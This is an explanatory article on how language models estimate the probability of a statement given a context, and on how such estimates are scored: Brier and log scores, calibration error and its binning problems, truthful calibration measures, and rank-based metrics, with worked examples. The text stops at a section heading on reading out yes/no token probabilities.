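# Training Language Models to Estimate the Probability of a Statement Given a Context, and Testing Those Estimates

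## What it means to estimate the probability of a statement given a context

In natural language processing, conditional probability estimation is the task of estimating how likely a statement (the proposition) is to be true given a piece of text (the context). The estimate is a number between 0 and 1, written P(proposition | context). Most systems that now do this are language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Without special training, they do it rather poorly. *Always Tell Me The Odds* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes their estimates as coarse and biased toward more frequent numbers. Training can improve the estimates, but someone must first decide what the correct probabilities are.

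Given the context "There was an accident on the highway", the proposition "Traffic was worse than usual" is likely but not certain, since everyone may have heard the news and stayed away. "Traffic was largely unaffected" is unlikely but possible, since the vehicles may have been out of the way within minutes. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) opens with this pair and presents a dataset of 210 such items, in which logic alone can't determine whether the proposition is true and its probability has to be judged from background knowledge.

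An older task, natural language inference, asks whether a context (the "premise") implies a proposition (the "hypothesis"), contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Neutral propositions can differ widely in probability. *Uncertain Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) collected probabilities for five neutral propositions about a man singing into a microphone. Four of them were that he performs a song (95%), is on stage (84%), is in a bar (14%), and is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium (0.6%).

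These probabilities have several uses. Some reasoning systems break a question into small claims, ask a language model for the probability of each and combine the answers. For example, *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) uses model estimates to fill in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables, each with a table of conditional probabilities. *Always Tell Me The Odds* notes that such reasoning systems tend to assume the individual estimates are accurate. Forecasters want probabilities for elections and wars. Some software compares probabilities with a threshold to decide when to abstain or pass a question to a stronger model. Some proposals for safer AI also depend on honest prediction. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from the nonprofit LawZero, describes a system whose core takes a statement and returns the probability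 that it is true.

### Tokens, logits and training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the vocabulary held only "yes" with a logit of 2 and "no" with a logit of 0, the probabilities would be 0.88 and 0.12. To write text, the program draws a token from this distribution, appends it and repeats. As *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, the probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from everything before it.

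That product is the probability of a string of words, not the probability that the words are true, a distinction LawZero also makes. "Traffic was worse than usual" may be almost certainly true and still be an improbable string, because there are dozens of other ways to state the same fact and each additional word multiplies the probability by another factor below one. Estimating the probability that a proposition is true requires a readout, a procedure that turns the model's output into one probability for the proposition. One can ask the model whether the proposition is true and take the probability of the token "yes", or have the model write out a number such as "0.35".

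Training changes the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its logits. Pretraining adjusts them to make the actual next token more probable throughout a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen dataset. For this task, each example might contain a context, a proposition and a target probability. A loss function measures how far the output is from the target, and each step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Reinforcement learning needs no target text. The model generates an output, a rule assigns it a reward, and the update makes highly rewarded outputs more probable. This is useful when the final estimate can be graded but there is no example of the reasoning that should lead to it.

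### The probability of a statement and confidence in an answer

Much of the research on language models and probability is about how likely a model's own answer is to be correct, which is different from how likely a given statement is to be true. *Confidence over Time* (2026) defines confidence as the probability that a specific generated response is correct. The two probabilities can be equal. If a model answers "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital, its confidence should equal the probability of the statement "Canberra is the capital of Australia". They differ when a model is asked for the chance that a fair coin will land heads. The statement "the coin will land heads" has probability 0.5, but a model that answers "one half" should be nearly certain that its answer is correct.

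For training, the two targets differ mainly in where their labels come from. To label answer confidence, one runs the model, grades its answer and records a 1 or a 0. That label applies only to the current model and goes out of date as the weights change. The label for the highway proposition depends on traffic, or on people's judgment of traffic, so it works equally well for any model. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) shows how different the targets can be. Its confidence prompt has the model estimate its chance of getting a multiple-choice question right, without asking for an answer. A model could do well at this by learning which subjects it is good at, without judging whether any particular option is correct.

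As a model gets better at factual questions, its confidence in its answers should rise toward 1, but its estimate of the probability that a stranger has diabetes should stay at whatever the evidence supports, however capable the model becomes. Training that rewards decisiveness on exam questions may well make the model overconfident in cases like the stranger's, where the evidence leaves the answer uncertain.

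Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, give evidence that the probability a model assigns to a statement depends on who appears to have made it, as well as on the proposition it expresses. They showed six open models a question with a candidate answer, placed either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Confidence in the same answer was higher when it appeared in the model's turn, by 16 to 27 percentage points on average depending on how they asked. Appearing there was not evidence that an answer was correct, because the experimenters placed each of the four options in the model's turn, whether right or wrong. It could have been evidence if the model had chosen the answer itself, since a good model's answers are often right. The gap between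 confidence and accuracy was also larger for answers in the model's turn, for every model and every way of asking.

Researchers sometimes substitute another quantity, the share of repeated tries in which a model gives the same answer. If it says "Paris" in 12 of 16 tries, the share is 0.75. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) points out that this share measures randomness in generation. Reading it as a degree of belief about the world requires assuming that the share of tries in which the model gives an answer equals its degree of belief that the answer is true.

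### What an estimate can be checked against

The most obvious way to check a probability estimate is to compare it with what happened. But each outcome is only 1 or 0, so we learn little about an estimate from one outcome. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) write in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that if a candidate given a 70% chance of winning loses, it is hard to say how much of the error was poor judgment and how much was bad luck. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, imagine two worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God picked the rainy days at random before the start of time, so each day's probability is 1 or 0. The weather records look the same in both, so no amount of data would let an observer work out which world it was.

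Outcomes can show that a model's estimates are wrong on average over a large group of cases, but they can't show whether any single estimate is right. If the estimates for a large group average 0.3 and half of the cases come true, some of the model's estimates for that group are wrong. Roth and colleagues prove that whenever two models disagree substantially on many cases, one can find a large group on which their average estimates also differ. The outcomes for that group must then be evidence against at least one of the models.

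Frequencies offer a firmer target when enough people or events match the context. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović et al., 2025) gives the example of a 45-year-old woman, a non-smoker with a body mass index of 29, who asks for her baseline probability of diabetes. The right number is the share of such women who have it. The paper takes shares like this from ten large US datasets and finds that the models of the time estimated them poorly. *OpenEstimate* (2025) computes similar targets by filtering real datasets on up to three conditions. But everyone belongs to many groups, by age, job or blood pressure for example, and each group has its own rate. A written context reduces this reference class problem by specifying which facts to condition on. However, few contexts match the variables recorded in a survey, and no survey covers the example of the man with the microphone.

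An estimate can also be compared with the posterior computed from a known probability model, which is the probability of the proposition given the evidence in the context. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) did this with a Bayesian network built from a US telephone survey on health, requiring at least 100 respondents for each combination of characteristics. An exact algorithm computed the probability that a described person had prediabetes or diabetes, and the language model received the same evidence in words (male, aged roughly 50 to 64, obese, with a history of high blood pressure). An estimate is right if it equals the computed probability, so each one can be checked without waiting for an outcome that depends partly on chance. However, the computed probability is only as accurate as the network. If the network's builders left out a link between two variables, a language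 model that correctly accounted for that link would score worse for doing so.

The remaining standard is human judgment, which counts an estimate as right if it is close to what people say. Chen and colleagues averaged two or three people's ratings for each pair, while Kamath and colleagues collected 25 to 30 per item on a scale from 0 to 100. With that many raters, the averages are stable. When a new group rated 30 of the items again, their average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the old ones. But people can agree on a number that is far from the real frequency. Kamath and colleagues also found no item on which raters closely agreed that the likelihood was medium, so an average near 50 usually covers a spread of opinions. A model that learns to output 0.5 for such an item matches the average rating, but not a judgment that the raters share.

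Human labels are still widely used because there are few alternatives. Wang and colleagues observe that accurate probabilities exist for census data and controlled Bayesian setups, but rarely for the commonsense propositions that make up most of what people might ask about.

### Calibration and sharpness

Estimates are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that about 70% of the propositions given a probability of 0.7 are true. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, gives a more general definition, in which the estimates for a chosen set of events must add up to the number of those events that occur. The usual definition is the case where the set contains all events with the same estimate.

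A model can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone distinguish true propositions from false ones. Suppose 400 of 1,000 propositions are true. A model that assigns 0.4 to every proposition is perfectly calibrated, like a weather forecaster who issues the long-run average every day, known as a climatological forecaster. Suppose a second model assigns 0.75 to 500 of the propositions, of which 375 are true, and 0.05 to the other 500, of which 25 are true. It is just as well calibrated but far more useful because its estimates are sharper, meaning that they are further from the base rate and closer to 0 or 1. A third model that assigned 1 and 0 to the same two groups would be sharper still, but it would be certain and wrong about 150 propositions.

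Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) drew the usual rule from such comparisons in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*: maximize sharpness subject to calibration. One can measure sharpness from the estimates alone, as Syrjänen (2025) stresses in *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models*, but measuring calibration also requires the outcomes. Calibration also depends on which cases one tests. Matta and colleagues note that a model can be calibrated on a whole benchmark but badly miscalibrated on one topic within it.

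That matters for decisions. Let $y_i$ be 1 if event $i$ occurs and 0 if not, and let $p_i$ be the estimate. To the person deciding, event $i$ is worth $a_i$ if it occurs and $b_i$ if it does not. Höltgen shows that

$$\sum_i \big(b_i + y_i (a_i - b_i)\big) = \sum_i \big(b_i + p_i (a_i - b_i)\big)$$

so that the total one actually receives equals the total one expected. The condition is that the estimates are calibrated within each group of events with equal stakes. A medical model that is calibrated over all patients but too low for the dangerous cases fails it, and those are the cases where the money and the lives are.

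Training a raw model to be a chat assistant often damages its calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this training raised accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions by 3.7 percentage points on average, but widened the gap between confidence and accuracy by 13.1 points.

### Why fine grading matters

Suppose a firm can pay $3,000 to prevent a failure that would cost it $1 million. If the probability of failure is 0.01, the expected loss is $10,000 and the firm should pay. If it is 0.001, the expected loss is $1,000 and the firm should not pay. Both probabilities would look like almost no chance on an ordinary chart, and a model whose smallest estimate above zero is 1% cannot distinguish them.

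Errors also grow when a system multiplies estimates. The probability that two claims both hold is P(A) × P(B | A), and longer arguments add more factors. If an argument has ten steps, each with probability 0.95 given the earlier ones, the probability that they all hold is about 0.60. If the model rounds every step down to 0.9, the result is 0.35; if it rounds every step up to 1, the result is 1. Errors in random directions would partly cancel, but the errors of a model that favors a few round numbers need not be random.

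The best evidence on how much rounding reduces accuracy comes from human forecasters. Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts of world events, rounded them to the midpoints of equal intervals and measured how much the squared error grew. It grew by 31% on average with two intervals, 12% with three and 2% with seven. For the "superforecasters", the top 2% of participants in each year, the increases were 562%, 236% and 40%, partly because their errors were tiny to begin with. When their forecasts were rounded to seven intervals, 86% of the added error came from the lowest and highest intervals and 2% from the middle one.

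Among all forecasters, rounding the most extreme estimates slightly improved the median result. Extra digits help only when the forecaster knows enough to justify them. Even the average superforecaster could use only about 11 equal intervals, which are far too coarse to distinguish 0.01 from 0.001. Testing that distinction against outcomes also takes a lot of data. Among 1,000 propositions, we would expect ten to be true if the probability were 0.01 and one if it were 0.001, so a test with 100 propositions would be unlikely to show which number was right.

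## How probability estimates are scored

One outcome reveals little about the quality of one estimate, so researchers score a model on many propositions and average the results. Suppose two forecasters assess the same 100 propositions, 40 of which are true. Forecaster A says 0.4 every time. Forecaster B says 0.8 for 40 of them, of which 30 are true, and 0.1 for the other 60, of which 10 are true. B is clearly better than A at telling true propositions from false ones. B's estimates are also a little off, since the propositions given 0.8 are true 75% of the time and those given 0.1 are true about 17% of the time. Some of the most popular scores measure only this kind of error, and not how well a forecaster tells true propositions from false ones.

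### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the estimate $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$ (1 for true, 0 for false):

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. A is off by 0.6 on the 40 true propositions and by 0.4 on the 60 false ones, so its score is (40 × 0.36 + 60 × 0.16) / 100 = 0.24. The same calculation gives B a score of 0.162.

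Squaring the difference makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes that a proposition has probability $p$ but reports $q$. The expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2 \;=\; q^2-2pq+p \;=\; (q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when $q=p$, so any other report has a worse expected score. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. The absolute difference lacks this property. Its expected value is $p+q(1-2p)$, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.4 expects a score of 0.48 from reporting 0.4 and a better score, 0.40, from reporting 0. The forecaster therefore does best by rounding every estimate to 0 or 1.

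The other common proper rule is the log score, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{Log score} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

Under the log score, A gets 0.673 and B gets 0.511. Pretraining minimizes this same score for the next token. The Brier and log scores differ most near 0 and 1. If a failure has probability 0.01 and the model estimates 0.001, its expected Brier score is less than 1% worse than if it had estimated 0.01, while its expected log score is about 25% worse. A test meant to distinguish tiny probabilities should therefore not rely on the Brier score alone. But the log score is infinite if a model assigns probability 0 to a true proposition, so evaluators often limit how close estimates can get to 0 or 1, and the result then depends partly on that limit.

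Brier scores from different papers may not be directly comparable. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) add up the squared errors for all answer options, which doubles the score for a true-or-false question, so A would get 0.48. The score also depends on the share of propositions that are true. If only 1% are true, a forecaster who always says 0.01 gets 0.0099 without knowing anything about the individual propositions.

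### What the Brier score is made of

Splitting the score into parts separates the forecaster's skill from the difficulty of the propositions. Put all propositions with the same estimate $p_k$ into a group of size $n_k$, and let $\bar y_k$ be the share of that group that is true and $\bar y$ the share of all propositions that is true. Then

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

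Reliability is a penalty for miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is a credit for sorting propositions into groups where the fraction that are true differs from the base rate. Uncertainty depends only on the propositions, and here it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

Forecaster A's reliability and resolution terms are both 0, so its score is the uncertainty term, 0.24. B's reliability term is 0.4 × 0.05² + 0.6 × 0.067² = 0.0037 and its resolution is 0.4 × 0.35² + 0.6 × 0.233² = 0.0817, so its score is 0.0037 − 0.0817 + 0.24 = 0.162. B's miscalibration adds only 0.0037 to its score. A forecaster C that used B's groups but gave the actual frequencies, 0.75 and 0.167, as its estimates would score 0.158.

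The split is exact only when all the propositions in a group have the same estimate. If a model gives nearly every proposition a different estimate, evaluators have to group similar estimates together, which makes the split approximate.

### Expected calibration error

The most widely used measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It cuts the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, usually of equal width, and compares the mean estimate $\bar p_b$ in each interval with the share $\bar y_b$ that is true:

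$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar y_b-\bar p_b\big|$$

A reliability diagram plots the same pairs, with perfect calibration on the diagonal. B's ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.067 = 0.06, and A's is 0. ECE therefore ranks A above B, even though A gives every proposition the same probability. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, attributes this to ECE not being a proper scoring rule.

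*The ACUTE Protocol* (2026), which concerns reading confidence from a model's internal activations, gives a starker example in which a model is right half the time. One estimator gives 0.75 whenever the model is right and 0.25 whenever it is wrong, so its estimates completely separate right answers from wrong ones. A second estimator always gives 0.5, which doesn't help to tell them apart. Lower scores are better on both measures, yet the first estimator has an ECE of 0.25 and the second has a perfect 0. The Brier score ranks them correctly, with 0.0625 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

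The same thing happens with real models. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators and measured how well their confidence matched their accuracy. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the ranked models, 0.127, but also missed the largest share of harmful content. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest ECE, 0.368. Its ECE was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones, because it flagged far too many items. Splitting results by the true label helps to locate errors, but it is not a fair test of calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster fails it. For example, A's 0.4 is too low by 0.6 among the true propositions alone.

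### How the grouping changes the answer

Expected calibration error (ECE) can depend heavily on the number of intervals used to group the estimates. Suppose half of a set of propositions are true, and a forecaster gives 0.501 for every true one and 0.499 for every false one. With ten equal intervals, the boundary at 0.5 puts the true and false propositions in separate groups, and the ECE is 0.499. With eleven, they share the middle group and the ECE is 0. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, use a version of this example to show that an arbitrarily small change in the estimates can change ECE by almost one half. Lu and colleagues found that, for image classifiers, changing the number of groups from 5 to 2,000 reversed the relation between accuracy and measured calibration.

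Errors also cancel within a group. Suppose the interval from 0.7 to 0.8 holds 20 propositions rated 0.71, of which 16 are true, and 20 rated 0.79, of which 14 are true. The mean estimate is 0.75 and 30 of the 40 are true, so the measured error is zero, even though the forecaster gave the higher estimate to the set with fewer true propositions. Putting all of B's estimates into one group would lower B's ECE from 0.06 to 0.02, because its overestimates would offset some of its underestimates.

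Small samples tend to inflate the measured ECE. Even if a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, the observed frequency in each group differs from the estimate by chance, and these differences can't cancel between groups because ECE adds up their absolute values. For 100 propositions that each have probability 0.5, a forecaster who says 0.5 gets an average ECE of about 0.04 with a single group and about 0.12 with ten groups of ten. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave the same estimates as B, 0.8 and 0.1, would average an ECE of about 0.04 with groups the size of B's. B's ECE of 0.06 is therefore weak evidence that it is miscalibrated.

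More data doesn't solve the problem if the analyst also keeps adding intervals. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) proves this for versions of ECE that weight each interval by its width. If the intervals keep narrowing while the number of estimates in each stays bounded, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's expected ECE stays above a fixed positive number, however large the sample. Wider intervals average out more of the noise but hide more detail.

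### Other ways to measure calibration

Equal-mass binning sorts the estimates and divides them into groups with equal numbers of estimates. It helps most when true propositions are rare and nearly all the estimates are small. Equal-width intervals then put almost all the estimates into the lowest group, so ECE compares little more than the average estimate with the overall fraction of propositions that are true. Equal-mass binning still requires choosing the number of groups. It is also awkward for language models that repeat a few round numbers, because a boundary can fall within a run of identical estimates. *Safety-Flag* used it as a check on ordinary ECE, and the ranking of the models did not change.

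*TCE* (Matsubara, Tax and colleagues, 2023) replaces the size of the gap with a statistical test. For each estimate, a binomial test checks whether the outcomes in its group are compatible with that probability, and the test-based calibration error is the percentage of estimates that the test rejects. This avoids a weakness of absolute gaps, which are always small when the probabilities are small. In one simulation, a model trained on data with 1% positive cases was tested on data with none. Its ECE was 0.0094, lower than the 0.0138 of a well-calibrated model on balanced data, but its test-based error was 95.5%, compared with 7.3% for the well-calibrated model.

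The drawback is that the test-based error depends heavily on sample size. With B's two groups and a 5% significance level, the test rejects neither 0.8 nor 0.1, so B's test-based error is 0%. With 1,000 propositions in the same proportions, the test rejects both and the error is 100%, although B's ECE is 0.06 in both cases. The test-based error therefore measures how sure we can be that estimates are off, not how far off they are.

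Cumulative-difference plots need no groups. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues sort the propositions by estimate, from lowest to highest, and add up the differences between outcome and estimate as they go:

$$C_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(y_i-p_i)$$

A flat line means good calibration, and the slope over any stretch is the average miscalibration there. If the true propositions are spread evenly within B's groups, the line climbs to 0.04 over the 60 low estimates and then falls to 0.02 over the 40 high ones. One summary number is the greatest distance from zero, here 0.04. Another is the distance between the highest and lowest points, also 0.04, which equals the largest total error over any run of neighboring estimates. By the paper's large-sample formula, the greatest distance from zero would average about 0.043 for a perfectly calibrated forecaster with B's estimates, so B's 0.04 is not evidence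 of miscalibration. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes the lack of arbitrary settings as an advantage where regulators use such metrics to check compliance. A miscalibrated forecaster's line can still stay close to zero if overestimates and underestimates alternate over short stretches.

#### Smooth calibration error

Błasiok and colleagues asked what a calibration measure should be measuring in the first place. They define the distance from calibration as the smallest average change to the estimates that would make them perfectly calibrated. The forecaster who says 0.499 and 0.501 is only 0.001 away, since moving every estimate to 0.5 would do it. A measure that tracks this distance is the smooth calibration error, which Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, write as a maximum over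 weight functions $\psi$. On a sample it is

$$\text{smCE}=\max_{\psi}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\psi(p_i)\,(y_i-p_i)$$

The weights lie between −1 and 1, and the weights of two estimates can't differ by more than the estimates do. Without the second condition, one could choose +1 or −1 separately for each distinct estimate, and the result would be ECE. The condition forces 0.499 and 0.501 to have nearly equal weights, so that forecaster's error is about 0.0005. For B, the best weights are 1 at 0.1 and 0.3 at 0.8, which give an error of 0.034.

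The true distance can depend on the contexts and propositions, so the estimates and outcomes alone may not determine it. The lower distance is the smallest true distance consistent with those estimates and outcomes. Błasiok and colleagues proved that the smooth error is always within a factor of two of the lower distance. They also proved that no measure computed only from estimates and outcomes can approximate the true distance better than quadratically, so a true distance of 0.1 may be hard to tell from one of around 0.01. They recommend that people who want to keep using ECE shift all the interval boundaries by a random amount and add the average interval width to the result.

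*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) applied a related measure, a smoothed ECE with a smoothing width of 0.05, to language models. The lower distance to calibration is guaranteed to be at most the measured error plus 0.05, so the measure is useful for finding gross miscalibration but not for separating two good models.

Estimates with a small smooth error can still lead to bad decisions. A forecaster who says 0.499 for every true proposition and 0.501 for every false one is only 0.001 from perfect calibration, but anyone who acts when the estimate exceeds 0.5 will be wrong every time. Gopalan and colleagues discuss such cases and a remedy from earlier work, which is to add a little random noise to the estimates before acting on them.

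### Measures that reward honest estimates

An evaluation measure is truthful if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected error. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, show that no earlier calibration measure had this property. They also show that, under all of those measures, replacing every estimate with the average estimate never increases the measured error on any sample. B could have cut its ECE from 0.06 to 0.02 by estimating 0.38 every time. Even without trying to game the measure, a developer who picks the version of a model with the lowest ECE may be picking the one whose estimates vary least.

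Their alternative, the averaged two-bin calibration error, splits the estimates at a threshold $q$, squares the total error on each side, and averages over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

$$\text{ATB}=\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{1}{N^2}\left(\Big(\sum_{p_i<q}(p_i-y_i)\Big)^2+\Big(\sum_{p_i\ge q}(p_i-y_i)\Big)^2\right)\right]$$

ATB works because the variances of independent outcomes add up. If $\pi_i$ is the true probability of proposition $i$, the expected ATB equals the error of the estimates measured against the $\pi_i$, plus $\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$. The first term is zero when the estimates equal the true probabilities. The second term comes from chance and doesn't depend on the estimates. Ordinary squared versions of ECE divide by the size of each group, so their chance term depends on the grouping, and a forecaster can reduce that term by merging groups.

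If the true probabilities in B's two groups are 0.75 and 0.167, then C is the honest forecaster. The average scores over many new samples of 100 propositions would then be roughly as follows.

| Forecaster | Estimates | Brier score | ECE | Averaged two-bin error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.240 | 0.039 | 0.0024 |
| B | 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.162 | 0.070 | 0.0031 |
| C | 0.75 and 0.167 | 0.158 | 0.045 | 0.0016 |

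A scores better than C on ECE, although C's estimates are exactly right. On the two-bin error, C scores best. A still scores better than B, because the two-bin error measures calibration and only B is miscalibrated. Like the two-bin error, the Brier score is truthful, but Hartline and colleagues point out that it is not a calibration measure, since it does not approach zero for calibrated forecasters such as A.

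Lu and colleagues extended the approach to questions with more than two answers. In their image experiments, the truthful measures showed the same trend when the number of groups changed. Their guarantee about rankings assumes the models are already nearly calibrated, and they warn that language models may not meet this condition after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

Combining proper scoring rules can also remove the incentive to report honestly. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) discusses a measure that takes the worst case over all proper scoring rules. Reporting its true probabilities gives a forecaster the best expected score under each rule separately, but not under this measure.

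These guarantees hold when the forecaster submits all its estimates before seeing any outcomes, as on a fixed test set but not in a live forecasting tournament. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, consider a forecaster that sees each outcome before making the next estimate. Suppose it gives 0.5 to heads on each of a run of fair coin flips, and slightly more than half come up heads. It can then give 0.5 to a few later events that it knows won't happen, until exactly half of the events it gave 0.5 have happened and its ECE is zero. Gokul and colleagues prove that no measure can prevent all such gains while also approaching zero for calibrated forecasters and staying above zero for miscalibrated ones. However, they construct measures under which the possible gain shrinks almost exponentially with the number of forecasts.

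### Checking estimates item by item

All of these measures pool propositions because each outcome is only 0 or 1. If the labels are probabilities instead, one can compare each estimate with its own label, without grouping propositions. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2024), in *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations*, consider two sources of such labels. Many people can each choose a category for the same item, with the share choosing each category taken as its probability, or a few people can each give a number on a continuous scale. They find the second much cheaper. Both methods score estimates against the judgments of people, who may disagree with each other.

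Comparing estimates with probability labels is a stricter test than ordinary calibration. If the labels are 0.75 for 40 propositions and 0.167 for 60, A's mean absolute error is 0.28 and B's is 0.06, so giving the base rate for every proposition no longer scores well. Absolute error is also less of a problem with these labels than with outcomes, because an estimate equal to its label has an error of zero.

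Evaluators should not round probabilistic labels to 0 or 1. Rounding a label of 0.7 up to 1 makes a correct estimate of 0.7 look 0.3 too low. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) tested a model that had no error when scored against the probabilistic labels. With rounded labels, its ordinary expected calibration error (ECE) stayed at 0.115 as the sample grew from 500 to 10,000. The larger samples reduced the spread of the ECE values but did not bring them closer to the correct value.

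Jiang and colleagues also relate a classifier's calibration to errors in its expected label score. The classifier assigns probabilities $\hat p_1,\dots,\hat p_K$ to $K$ ordered labels, such as "no", "in the middle" and "yes", and each label $y_j$ has a value $f(y_j)$, say 0, 0.5 and 1. The expected label score is $\tilde s=\sum_j f(y_j)\,\hat p_j$, so probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 give 0.65. The same score computed from the true label distribution is $s$, and $\delta$ is an upper bound on the classifier's item-level calibration error, which is the average absolute gap between its label probabilities and the true ones.

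With two labels valued 0 and 1, the mean absolute error of the score equals the calibration error exactly. With $K$ labels, if the lowest value is 0,

$$\mathbb{E}\,|s-\tilde s|\;\le\;\frac{K\,f(y_K)}{2}\,\delta$$

The main theorem bounds the classifier's ranking risk, which is the chance that it puts two items in the wrong order. This risk exceeds the lowest achievable risk by at most a constant times $\delta$, where the constant depends on the number of labels and their values. With two labels, this is because a model can rank two propositions in the wrong order only if its errors on them add up to at least the difference between their true probabilities. Small errors can therefore reverse only pairs whose true probabilities are close.

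For more than two labels, the theorem needs an assumption about order. If one item favors a label over the label just below it more strongly than another item does, it must also favor the higher label more strongly in every lower pair of neighboring labels. In natural language inference, this roughly means that an item more likely to be "implied" than "neutral" is also more likely to be "neutral" than "contradicted". Wang and colleagues describe the assumption as requiring a distribution with a single peak, which conveys the idea but is not the condition in the original paper. Film ratings illustrate the difficulty. A film that half its viewers rate 1 and half rate 5 has the same mean as one that everybody rates 3, and no single number can order the two correctly for every purpose. Wang and colleagues say that the condition does not always hold for their model, which spreads probability over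 many bins. With only "true" and "false", the assumption holds automatically because there are no lower pairs to compare.

The theorem shows that good item-level calibration implies good ranking and, for a fixed set of labels, a small absolute error. Poorly calibrated estimates can still rank items well, since adding 0.1 to every estimate changes the calibration but not the order.

In an experiment on indirect answers to yes-or-no questions ("Are you in on Monday?" "Should be!"), Jiang and colleagues compared four language models of increasing size. Mean absolute error against human numbers fell steadily from 0.183 for the smallest model to 0.155 for the largest, and ranking risk fell from 0.245 to 0.214. ECE did not improve steadily with size. The second-largest model scored worst with 5 groups, and the second-smallest scored worst with 100. Jiang and colleagues had expected larger models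 to be better calibrated, and took the steady improvement on the other two measures as support for those measures. But larger models also tend to understand the answers better, which lowers absolute error just as better calibration does, so the support is weaker than it looks.

### Scores that use only the order

Rank-based measures ignore the size of the estimates and check only their order. Which one applies depends on the labels.

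Spearman correlation needs graded labels, such as human ratings. It ranks the propositions once by estimate and once by label, and measures how well the two rankings agree. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of proposition $i$ and there are no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

with 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs only true-or-false outcomes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true proposition has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting one half. A gets 0.5, the same as guessing. B orders 1,500 of the 40 × 60 = 2,400 true-false pairs correctly, ties 800 and reverses 100, so its AUROC is (1,500 + 400) / 2,400 = 0.79. B has many ties because its estimates are coarse. Its AUROC would rise if it gave some of the true propositions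 now at 0.1 a higher estimate than the false ones there.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of chosen pairs of propositions in which the model gives the more probable one the higher estimate. The labels need only record which proposition is more plausible, not its probability, and people can often judge this even when they couldn't justify a specific number. Wang and colleagues build some of their tests this way.

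A model can have a perfect AUROC and still be badly calibrated. Suppose it assigns 0.02 to each of the 40 true propositions and 0.01 to each of the 60 false ones. Its AUROC is 1, but its ECE is about 0.40 and its Brier score is 0.38, far worse than A's 0.24. Anyone who relied on these estimates to decide whether to buy insurance would make bad decisions. The model is still more useful than A, because mapping 0.02 to 1 and 0.01 to 0 would make its estimates perfect on these propositions, while no correction could make A's estimates distinguish between propositions.

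## Reading a probability out of an existing model and correcting it

Suppose a developer wants the probability of "Traffic was worse than usual" given "There was an accident on the highway". An existing model can estimate it without further training, but there are several ways to read out the estimate, and they can give quite different numbers for the same model and statement. The token probabilities below for the highway example are made up to show the arithmetic.

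### Token probabilities for "yes" and "no"

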